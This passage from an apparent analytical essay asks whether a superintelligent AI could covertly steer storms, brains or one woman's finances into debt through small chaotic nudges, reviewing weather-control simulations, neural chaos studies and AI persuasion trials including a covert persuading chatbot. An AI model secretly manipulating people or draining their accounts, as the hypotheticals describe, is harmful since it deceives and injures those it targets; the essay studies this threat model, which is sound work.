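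Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and it worked every time. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average. They also adjusted a set of 61 forecasts to match 32 days of weather. Those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and still detectably better than chance at 33 days. They suggested that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the atmosphere would be more predictable than Lorenz's argument implies.

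But they could make these adjustments only because they knew what the weather had done. In the doubling map, for example, someone who has recorded for 40 steps whether the number was in the upper or lower half of the range knows the first 40 binary digits of the starting number. A "forecast" made afterward from those digits will get all 40 steps right, but a controller who could measure only 20 digits at the start would have been guessing after step 20.

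In the doubling map, hindsight recovers the true starting number, but GraphCast's adjusted starting states may not be closer to the truth than the originals. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. This is partly because Pangu-Weather can't use all of the adjusted data, but much of the adjustment probably compensated for faults in GraphCast itself.

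Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested this in a later study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, by leaving the starting state alone and adjusting GraphCast itself to match the known weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. A close match therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

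They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. So some of the correction may be real, although the two models could share faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, and for now their view seems the better one.

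Even if the longer limit is right, nobody knows how to find the adjusted starting states in time to use them. A system trying to steer a person would have the same difficulty. Once a woman is in debt, the system could search her past for a delay that leads to the debt in its model, and it would probably find one if it had enough details to adjust. But to steer her, it would have to identify the right delay before her train left.

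## Hurricanes: simulated attempts to steer storms with small changes

Vonich and Hakim worked backwards from weather that had already happened to a starting state that would have produced it. A similar calculation can start from weather that somebody wants. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed controlling the weather this way, through a series of small, precisely calculated changes to the atmosphere. *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, by Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, says he expected the necessary changes to become smaller as observations and forecasts improved. Believers in the steering argument similarly expect that a superintelligence could make smaller changes because it would know more than people do.

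### Iniki and Andrew

Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner, in *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, made a first, admittedly crude attempt to steer a simulated storm. They used 4D-Var, a method that forecasting centres use to look for the smallest change to a simulation's starting state that makes it match new observations. To control the storm, the team replaced some of the observations with a goal.

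The simulations used two hurricanes from 1992, Iniki, which struck Hawaii, and Andrew, which struck Florida. In one experiment, the goal was for the simulated Iniki to be in a different position after six hours. *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather* (Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn, 2011) reports that the storm reached the new position, continued parallel to its original track and missed the island of Kauai.

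Other experiments tried to reduce damage. The computer looked for the lowest value of

size of the change + weight × damage,

where damage was the value of the property in each place multiplied by the fraction that the wind would destroy. That fraction was zero below 25 metres per second and rose to one at 90. The main study of this kind is *A 4D‐Var study on the potential of weather control* (Henderson, Hoffman and colleagues, 2005). In its Andrew experiment, the computer could change only the temperature of the air. It warmed some bands of air around the hurricane and cooled others, in places by more than 0.6 °C. The disturbance moved inwards as a ring and reached the centre at the planned time. Six hours after the change, no land had damaging winds. Two hours later, damaging winds were spreading inland again.

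The change of about a degree covered such a large volume of air that Hoffman and Grassotti's team say it would take an enormous amount of energy. One heat source they considered was a satellite that would collect solar power and beam it down as microwaves. A single satellite might deliver 6 gigawatts, enough to heat an area 2 km across at the intensity they had in mind.

The team describes these as perfect-model experiments because the uncontrolled simulation stood in for the real storm. Nobody has a perfect model of a real hurricane. For example, the simulated storms were too weak, and the simulated Iniki missed Kauai unless the team started it one degree (about 100 km) east of the real storm's position. The computer calculated its changes for the simulated storm, and the real one might have responded differently.

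One test partly answers this objection. The team calculated the changes for Andrew on a 20 km grid, then applied them in a simulation with a 7 km grid and more realistic physics. The changes still weakened the winds. But the finer simulation began from the same storm, so the changes were still calculated with perfect knowledge of its starting state.

Planning further ahead would have been harder. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a small change needs time to grow, but the storm becomes less predictable over that time. A hurricane's inner workings change within a day or less, which limits how early anyone can calculate a useful push. They suggested either watching the storm and pushing it regularly, or changing the large-scale winds that carry it, perhaps a week ahead. Later researchers have tried both in simulations.

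### A controller that sees only noisy observations

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) designed a fairer test. One simulation stands in for nature. The controller receives only noisy observations of it, estimates its state from them, makes a forecast and chooses a push. The push then acts on the simulation itself, even if the estimate was wrong.

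They tried this on Lorenz's 1963 model. The model's state circles within one of two regions, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and switches between them at irregular times. The controller had to keep the state on one wing, using the following procedure.

1. Every eight steps, take a noisy reading of all three variables and update three slightly different estimates of the state.
2. Run all three estimates forward for about four circuits of a wing.
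3. If none of the forecasts switches wings, do nothing.
4. If at least one does, compare it with a forecast that stays, and use the difference between them to choose a small push for each of the next seven steps.

With pushes of 0.05 units, the hidden simulation stayed on its wing for 8,000 steps, or about 107 circuits, in 39 of 40 trials. Pushes of 0.02 worked in only 2 of 40 trials, and pushes of 0.5 worked in 21. Random pushes did not work, and the controller rarely succeeded when it forecast less than two and a half circuits ahead.

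In the doubling map, a single push could select the outcome only if it was larger than the controller's error. Here a push of 0.05 was less than a sixth of the typical error in the controller's estimate (0.32). This could work because the controller pushed many times and any position on the right wing met its goal. Many pushes failed to prevent an upcoming switch, but control became less reliable when Miyoshi and Sun left those pushes out, so their effects must have added up. The pushes were also larger than they sound, at about 9% of the distance the system moved in one step.

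In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used the same approach to prevent extreme events in another simplified model, even though the controller could observe only part of the system.

The controller in Miyoshi and Sun's test no longer has the exact state, but it still has the exact laws, because the same equations produce both "nature" and the forecasts. This is a large advantage, as the fish-pond example showed when the forecaster's equation was slightly wrong.

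### Drying the air around a storm

In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone, the general term for hurricanes and typhoons, instead of a toy model. They simulated an idealised storm 101 times, with slightly different humidity at the start of each run. They picked one run at random to stand in for the real storm, and the controller used the other 100 as its ensemble of forecasts. Once the storm had formed, the controller spent 96 hours estimating its state from hourly observations. Over the next 72 hours, it could act once an hour to try to weaken the storm.

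At each opportunity to intervene, the controller ran its 100 forecasts one hour ahead and used them to estimate how differences in the present air were related to differences in the storm's central pressure an hour later. A weaker storm has a higher central pressure, so the goal was to raise the pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The controller treated 960 as if it had already been observed, and calculated the smallest change to the present air consistent with that pressure.

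Sawada and colleagues then limited this change to what people might conceivably do. The controller could only remove water vapour, and only from the lowest layer of the atmosphere within 500 km of the storm's centre. They tried six settings for how selectively it chose where to dry the air. At the least selective setting, it dried nearly all the air near the surface around the storm. At stricter settings, it dried only the places where the calculated change was largest compared with the controller's uncertainty.

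The storm weakened in every setting except the most selective. With the three least selective settings, it began to weaken within 24 hours. The next two took longer to produce a similar result. The controller tended to dry the air about 250 km from the storm's centre, on the side with the most active storm clouds. Less water then condensed in the eyewall, the ring of cloud around the eye, which left less heat to drive the winds.

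Hlywiak and Nolan earlier tested weakening hurricanes by cooling the sea, which would have required treating about 10⁵ km². Sawada and colleagues estimate that their method could work with less than 10³ km² at a time. That is an improvement, but the smaller figure covers only one hour. Seventy-two separate areas of 10³ km², one for each hour, would total about 7 × 10⁴ km², not far below the earlier figure.

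The controller also removed about 0.5 grams of water vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 km², that comes to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. Sawada and colleagues compare this drying to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. A chemical film on the water might achieve such a cut under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well it would work on a rough ocean. Moving the operation every hour would also be difficult.

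The controller also had excellent data, with wind, temperature and humidity readings about every 10 km across the storm and wind speeds accurate to 0.1 metres per second. The storm sat in uniform surroundings over a sea of constant temperature, and the forecasts used the same model that simulated the storm itself. Sawada and colleagues tested each setting on only one storm, so they could not report a success rate. They say their aim was to offer a way to search for useful interventions, not to show that cyclones are controllable.

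### Hurricane Sandy inside an AI model

Hoffman also suggested changing the winds that carry a storm. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose doing this with small, well-timed nudges that the atmosphere would amplify. They hope to turn hurricanes away from cities and weaken heatwaves, freezes and floods.

Researchers often stress how little energy steering a storm might take, citing a figure of less than 2% of the system's total. Two per cent of a real jet stream's energy would still be a huge amount, and the figure comes from a model with only three variables, one for the strength of the jet stream and two for the large eddies that interact with it. In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) describe controllers for this model that act only when the flow becomes unstable or seems likely to enter a dangerous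 state.

The same group's main storm test is *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026). It uses Aurora, one of the AI models that Selz and Craig tested, to simulate Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in October 2012. The researchers changed the simulated air once, at the start of a seven-day forecast, and measured how far this had moved the storm by the end.

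The researchers chose three areas in the Caribbean, each 300 km in radius, where neighbouring parcels of air were separating quickly. To imitate an extreme form of cloud seeding, they dried the air in these areas and warmed it by an average of 21 °C in the lowest of three layers and 13 °C in the highest.

| Change at the start | Shift in Sandy's position after seven days |
|---|---|
| Full strength, three chosen areas | 361 km |
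| Half strength, same areas | 121 km |
| One-sixth strength, roughly what cloud seeding can do | 9 km |
| Full strength, radius cut to 100 km | 18 km |
| Full strength, randomly chosen areas | 98 km on average |
| Up to 2.5 °C of warming over three very broad areas of the Pacific | 508 km |

Changes in the chosen areas moved the storm almost four times as far as changes in random ones. Most of the shift came late. In the first five days, the Caribbean changes moved Sandy only about 36 km. The storm then reached a point where its exact position determined whether a trough of low pressure would pull it towards New Jersey. Over the next two days, the difference grew tenfold, and the altered storm headed out into the Atlantic. This resembles the single push at a tipping point that Nishikawa and Ott simulated.

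It is uncertain whether a real hurricane would respond this way. Huang told ASU News (*'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather*, 2026) that the team trusted Aurora partly because it correctly predicted Sandy's landfall five days ahead. But Aurora's training data include the period when Sandy occurred, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a new storm would be. More importantly, a model can forecast weather well and still be wrong about the effect of an artificial change. Aurora learned from records of real weather, which presumably contain no case of the air over three large areas suddenly becoming 20 °C warmer. It also has no built-in rule that conserves energy or mass.

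Aurora doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow, but this is less of a problem here because the changes to Sandy's surroundings were very large. Making the same changes in a physics-based model, as Pu, Mu and colleagues did for Typhoon Chanthu, would be a useful check.

Even if Aurora responds correctly, these are again perfect-model experiments, in which the researchers compared two runs of the same model, one with the change and one without. In practice, a controller would have to know days ahead which side of the dividing point the storm would reach. A shift of 36 km decided Sandy's path in the simulation, and five-day forecasts are typically off by much more than that. The researchers also measured how far the storm moved without choosing where it should go, and moving a storm away from New Jersey is easier than sending it to a particular harbour.

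*Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* acknowledges several of these limits and calls its results a sensitivity analysis rather than a practical strategy. Huang and colleagues are more hopeful in their essay, which gives slightly different figures for Sandy and reports two other Aurora experiments. One made the 2021 Texas freeze about 10 °C less severe, and the other reduced the moisture carried by an atmospheric river, a long band of humid air, by about 5%.

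### When to push

The best moment for a push can be calculated exactly in the tent map, a close relative of the doubling map. The tent map doubles a number in the lower half of the range from 0 to 1 and replaces a number in the upper half with twice its distance from 1. Small differences double at every step.

Finkel (2026), in *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations*, wants to study rare events such as extreme storms, not to cause them. Finkel takes a simulation that contains such an event, goes back a number of steps, makes small random changes and runs it forward again to produce new versions of the event. Suppose the changes are no larger than 2⁻ᴷ and the extreme values fill a range of width 2⁻ᴹ. The best number of steps to go back is then

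A = K − M.

For K = 14 and M = 9, this is five steps. The changes grow to 2⁻¹⁴ × 2⁵ = 2⁻⁹, the width of the target. Going back fewer steps produces near-copies of the original event, because the changes have too little time to grow. Each step beyond five halves the share of runs that still end in an extreme event, and beyond ten hardly any do.

A controller's error about the present state plays the same role as the random changes. Suppose the controller knows the number to within 2⁻¹⁴, can push it by at most 2⁻¹⁰ and needs to move it by a quarter of the range. The push takes at least eight steps to grow that large. If the target is 2⁻⁹ wide, the error outgrows it after five steps, so there is no good time to push. If the target is a sixteenth of the range, the error fits inside it for ten steps, so the controller can push eight, nine or ten steps ahead.

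The best moment is harder to find in more realistic systems, where errors grow at different rates at different times. In earlier work on a simulated planet covered by ocean, Finkel found that the best moment came when random changes had grown to about two-thirds of their eventual size. For events with a probability of around one in a thousand, the push would have come much later under the tent-map rule. Finkel suspects that the rule fails there because weather processes run at many different speeds.

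One attempt to steer Sandy may have failed because it came too late. When the researchers seeded clouds over the North Pacific four days into the seven-day forecast, the storm's final position did not change. Atmospheric waves take about 90 hours to travel from the central Pacific to the place where Sandy turned, so the effect would have arrived after the forecast ended. However, the late attempt also used different sites from the successful ones, so timing may not be the only reason it failed.

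### How small a small push is

These researchers call a push small when it is small compared with the storm, even though it is far larger than anything a person does. The three Caribbean areas in the Sandy experiment cover about 850,000 km², more than twice the size of Germany. Warming all the air in the three layers by the stated amounts would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ joules, close to the energy humanity uses in a month. Cloud seeding would not have to supply that energy, because water vapour releases heat when it turns to ice. But present-day seeding increases rain or snow by only 5–15%, over areas of at most about 10,000 km².

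Cooling the sea is no easier. According to the University of Miami's *Artificial ocean cooling to weaken hurricanes is futile, study finds* (2022), cooling the largest area Hlywiak and Nolan tested weakened their simulated hurricanes by only 15%. Cooling that area would require removing more than 100 times as much energy from the ocean as the United States consumed in 2019.

People have tried a much smaller intervention on a real storm. Sawada and colleagues recount that in September 1961, an aircraft carrying eight canisters of silver iodide flew into Hurricane Esther to seed its clouds. A second aircraft then measured less energy in the winds near the eyewall. Project Stormfury, an American programme that tested the idea over the next two decades, never confirmed that seeding weakens hurricanes.

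Preliminary experiments by Hoffman and colleagues offer some support for the idea that a superintelligence could steer storms with much smaller pushes. Halving the spacing of their grid more than halved the energy needed, because the computer could design a more detailed change. If that continued from 20 km down to about 20 metres, the energy would fall at least a thousandfold. But the controller would then have to measure and alter the air in much finer detail, and it would have less time to act on its measurements because small structures change quickly.

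Smaller pushes also tend to need more repetition. Moving Sandy with one push took an extreme change to the air, but the researchers suggest that weaker changes might work if the seeding were repeated over the first three days. Sawada's controller acted every hour for three days.

A wrong-number call is small in the sense that it takes the caller almost no effort. The storm researchers instead judge a push by its size relative to what it moves, and by that measure the equivalent push on a woman's finances would be much larger. Miyoshi and Sun's pushes were about 9% of the system's own movement at each step. A comparable push might take 9% of what she spends each month, and keep taking it whenever she seemed likely to get out of debt. A superintelligent system would need access to her bank account and up-to-date forecasts of her finances, and she could notice the missing money on her statements.

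## One person's mind: small covert nudges against open persuasion

A few words can change what a person does next, and they take far less energy than moving a storm. If the brain amplifies small causes as the atmosphere does, a system might be able to get someone to make a particular decision by choosing a tiny stimulus, such as an odd phrase or a phone ringing at a certain moment.

### One extra spike

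Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from the part of living rats' cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. The doubling map multiplies a difference by only two at each step.

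This could help a system steer someone, since a tiny push could spread through the brain, but the cortex amplifies its own stray spikes in the same way. London and colleagues calculated that this makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, unrelated to anything the animal senses. A brain that relied on the exact timing of single spikes would therefore be very unreliable. The researchers think the cortex relies mainly on firing rates, the number of spikes neurons produce over a period, which one stray spike hardly changes.

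Even so, a single neuron can sometimes affect behaviour. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond to a weak electric current in the somatosensory cortex, then made a single neuron there fire a short burst of spikes. On average, the burst produced a response in 5% of trials, though the effect varied greatly between neurons. Neurons that excite others had a weak effect, while neurons that probably inhibit others had a stronger but less consistent one.

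Researchers can partly predict which neurons matter. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that excitatory neurons had more influence on behaviour if they reacted strongly to whisker touch. Location also matters. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating single neurons in the thalamus, which passes whisker signals on to the cortex, had no such effect.

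A response in 5% of trials is only a shift in the odds. The experimenters also had an electrode right beside the neuron and a rat they had trained to answer this kind of signal, while someone placing wrong-number calls has neither.

### Less than a second of foresight

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues measured how fast small differences spread in a detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons. They ran the simulation twice from exactly the same state, varying only the random events that also occur in real neurons, mainly at synapses, the connections between neurons, which often fail to pass on a spike. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs.

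When the researchers switched off the randomness, a single extra spike still led to completely different activity. An electric current so small that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds had the same effect.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by Heninger and Johnson, collects measurements of how fast such errors grow. In connected neurons from guinea pigs, they doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. During epileptic seizures, errors in the activity of the whole brain doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At the guinea pig rate, errors double 100 to 200 times a second, so predicting one more second ahead would require another 30 to 60 decimal places of precision. Even if errors doubled only every half-second, predicting one more hour ahead would require over 2,000 more decimal places.

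This is the basis of AI Impacts' estimate that neuron-level prediction fails within a second. Researchers still disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic, because recordings from the scalp can't easily distinguish chaos from noise. Either would spoil a prediction of someone's decision.

Repeated correction kept the metal ribbon on its orbit long after any forecast would have failed. According to AI Impacts, controlling a brain this way would require acting more than once a second, and some of the corrections would have to be microscopic and made inside the brain, because some of the disturbances start there. The main problem is delivering those corrections, since a phone call can't send one to a chosen synapse. The amount of data is a lesser problem, because two bits per second are enough to keep a single kind of error in check if it doubles every half-second.

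A brain might be easier to control if the noise inside it averages out at some intermediate scale, such as large groups of neurons. The uncertainty that matters would then come from the person's surroundings, which somebody else may be able to control. AI Impacts thinks the noise could average out this way in some parts of the brain at some times, but doubts that it does in all of them.

### Habits and close decisions

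People are still predictable in many ordinary ways. A woman gives the same answer whenever someone asks her name, although her neurons presumably never fire in exactly the same pattern twice.

Nolte and colleagues saw reliable responses in their simulation too. They fed it signals that other researchers had recorded in a rat's thalamus while its whiskers moved. Some neurons then fired at the same moments in every run, to within a few milliseconds or less, despite the noise and chaos. The fibres carrying these signals supplied only 7% of the connections to neurons in one layer of the cortex and an even smaller share in the layers below. The finer details of the activity still diverged as fast as before.

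AI Impacts describes a similar effect in rabbits. Activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but when a rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise, the activity settles into a repeating pattern specific to that smell. Evidently, an outside stimulus can produce a reliable response when the brain is already set up to recognise it. This suggests that clear signals, such as a bill or a job offer, would steer a person more reliably than faint disturbances.

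Faint disturbances could still matter when a decision is close. Suppose a woman accepts a loan if her inclination plus a random disturbance comes out above zero, and that the disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These are the chances that she accepts:

| Her inclination | No nudge | Nudge of 0.1 | Nudge of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (0) | 50% | 54% | 98% |
| Firmly against (−2) | 2.3% | 2.9% | 50% |

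A tiny nudge therefore shifts the odds a little if she is undecided, and hardly at all if she isn't. Making her decision nearly certain takes a nudge twice as large as the typical disturbance. A system that could foresee the disturbance could use a much smaller nudge, because it could wait until she was about to fall just short of accepting. But if the disturbance comes from the fine detail of her neurons' activity, the system would have less than a second's warning.

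### Whether chaos protects people from manipulation

AI Impacts argues that a superintelligence could not manipulate a person by simulating their brain if nobody can make a copy that keeps behaving like the original. Some people expect a superintelligence to test many sentences on the simulation, then use the most effective one on the person. Chaos might also protect people from adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered slightly to produce a wrong response. Such attacks can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another, but they seem less likely to work on a brain whose exact response is unpredictable.

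AI Impacts infers that people are harder to manipulate than one might have thought, and that there may be a fairly low limit to how skilled a manipulator can be. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, but had not yet done so.

The inference is strongest against a plan that depends on one exact reaction. Simulated copies of a person that soon diverge from the original might still help estimate how likely an approach is to work. If one sentence persuaded 600 of 1,000 copies and another persuaded 400, the system could try the first. The copies would be less useful if their statistics also drifted unpredictably, as happens in some chaotic systems.

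People already predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. AI Impacts thinks the resulting rules of thumb may predict behavior more than a second ahead better than a neuron-level model would, much as past weather records are a better guide to a day next spring than a detailed forecast.

This weakens the argument that chaos protects people, because a manipulator can use rules of thumb too. Advertisers and con artists influence people without modelling their neurons. A planner limited to human methods might still use them far better than any human does, and experiments with current AI systems give some idea of how much better.

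### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

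The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Most could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
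| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI did this without a detailed model of anyone's brain. The researchers gave it the same general strategy for everyone, which was to provide a lot of information. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

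A conversation's persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in it, and less closely with the number of accurate claims. The AI was ahead on all ten issues and in almost every group Hackenburg and colleagues examined. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that tailoring arguments to the individual added comparatively little. These findings support the view that influence doesn't depend on predicting a particular brain.

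The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

But even the AI didn't control what any one person thought. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans. A system that needed to convert one particular opponent would have had about an even chance of doing so in a single conversation.

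The AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase such effects.

The participants had also agreed to sit through the conversations for pay. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use these systems.

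### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

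The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The gap may make hidden arguments look weaker than they are. The open conversation came at the end, so the researchers presumably measured its effect while it was fresh. Some people may also have heard few of the hidden arguments, because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. But secrecy requires this waiting, since a chatbot that kept bringing up the same policy would soon have made people suspicious. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

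The people in the first group, like someone who answers a wrong-number call, didn't know that anything was steering them. But the chatbot's arguments worked through their meaning, so the researchers knew in advance which way each one should push people. A wrong-number call carries no message, so any effect on the woman's finances would come through a chain of later events, and the system would have to work out for her in particular whether that chain led towards debt or away from it.

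In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The hidden chatbot did some of both, because its users could inspect its reasons but not its purpose, whereas the call offers no reasons.

The trial is therefore a point of comparison for steering by chance and can't show that such steering fails. An average would miss some of the effects that matter here. If wrong-number calls pushed as many people into debt as they kept out of it, the overall debt rate would stay the same even though many lives had changed. Still, the hidden chatbot achieved very little with eight weeks, regular contact and a known direction in which to push. A system that relied on a few accidents would need to produce a larger effect with fewer opportunities to influence the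 person.

### How a person can cancel small pushes

Nobody can predict which of two loans a woman will take if she tosses a fair coin. The brain may have its own way of doing this, as AI Impacts speculates that it uses chaos to generate random numbers when being unpredictable is an advantage. Suppose a system can get her to choose the worse loan 90% of the time when she decides in her usual way. If she tosses a coin for half of her decisions, its success rate falls to

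0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%.

If she tosses a coin every time, it falls to 50%. But she then takes the worse loan half the time, which may be more often than if she had thought the choice through without interference. The coin also doesn't help if both lenders charge ruinous interest. It gives little protection against a system that can act again after seeing how the coin landed, like the controller in partial control, which always moves second.

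Breaking contact works better against a system that keeps correcting, because the system loses both its information about the person and its means of influencing them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could end the conversation after two exchanges. A woman who changes her phone number stops getting calls from anyone who doesn't know the new one, but a system could still reach her through her bank, her employer or what she sees other people choosing.

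She can also correct for the pushes faster than they build up. Suppose interest and fees make any shortfall in her account grow by 10% a month, and a system adds £10 to it every month. If she then repays half of the shortfall each month, it settles at about £11, however long the system continues. If she repays only 5%, it grows by 4.5% a month even without further pushes, because 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. She has to repay more than about 9% a month to keep it from growing by itself.

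This defence fails if she can't undo a push once she notices it, as when she has signed a five-year contract. It also fails if the system learns her habits and uses them. If she always rings her brother when her bank balance is low, the system can wait to nudge her until he is abroad.

She also has to see the change as a problem before she can correct it. She would see a missing £10 that way but not a new opinion, because people who change their minds usually believe the new view is right. Warnings can help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy proposals in which a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to persuade them. One version of the warning also showed them the chatbot's exact instructions. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a little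 teaching about AI also offers some protection. Knowing that a machine wrote a message seems to be less useful, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

A delayed train comes with no such warning, and a woman who thinks the delay is an accident has no reason to be on her guard. But many of her corrections don't depend on suspicion. She would call ahead and catch the next train whether a system or a broken signal had caused the delay.

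## Life histories: how far a person's future can be foreseen

To push a woman into debt over several years, a system would need to predict how her life would go without its interference. Otherwise it couldn't determine whether or how to intervene. Sociologists have used detailed records of thousands of lives to test how well anyone can make such predictions.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

A long-running American study follows children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They also visited homes, tested the children and questioned their teachers.

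*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that the researchers ran before releasing the data they had collected when the children were 15. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid entries.

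The organisers scored the entries by R², the share of the squared error that a forecast removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.06 or less for the other four outcomes. Even the 0.19 is less impressive than it sounds, because it shrinks the typical error by only

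1 − √(1 − 0.19) = 10%.

For a yes-or-no event, a low R² means that the forecast hardly separates one person from another. Suppose ten in a hundred women fall into debt, and a forecast with an R² of 0.05 gives each woman her own probability. If those probabilities are right on average, they typically differ from 10% by

√(0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07.

The system might learn that one woman's risk is 17% and another's is 3%. A lender with a million customers could profit from knowing this, but it is little help in predicting what will happen to either woman.

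A simple model did nearly as well as the winners. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus an earlier measurement, at age nine, of the outcome or something closely related. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for families where the event had happened.

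The contest ended in 2017, so its scores show what the methods of that time could do with this survey. They don't set a limit on what AI can do.

### Why the forecasts missed

Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the contest, gave Princeton's school of public affairs two possible explanations (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories lack some important variables.

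Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

They divide the error of any such forecast into two parts:

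expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Children with identical values on every variable in the data will still get different grades, and the spread of those grades around their average is the irreducible error. The learning error comes from the model's mistakes in estimating that average.

Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. Adding variables would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because fewer families would be alike. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions can be answered in more ways than there are people alive, so a model with thousands of variables has to generalise from people who differ in many ways.

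"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with the variables supplied. Four of the children show what was missing. Grade averages run from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | After she was nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | For one term he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
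| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and several relatives had helped her and her mother through a difficult period |
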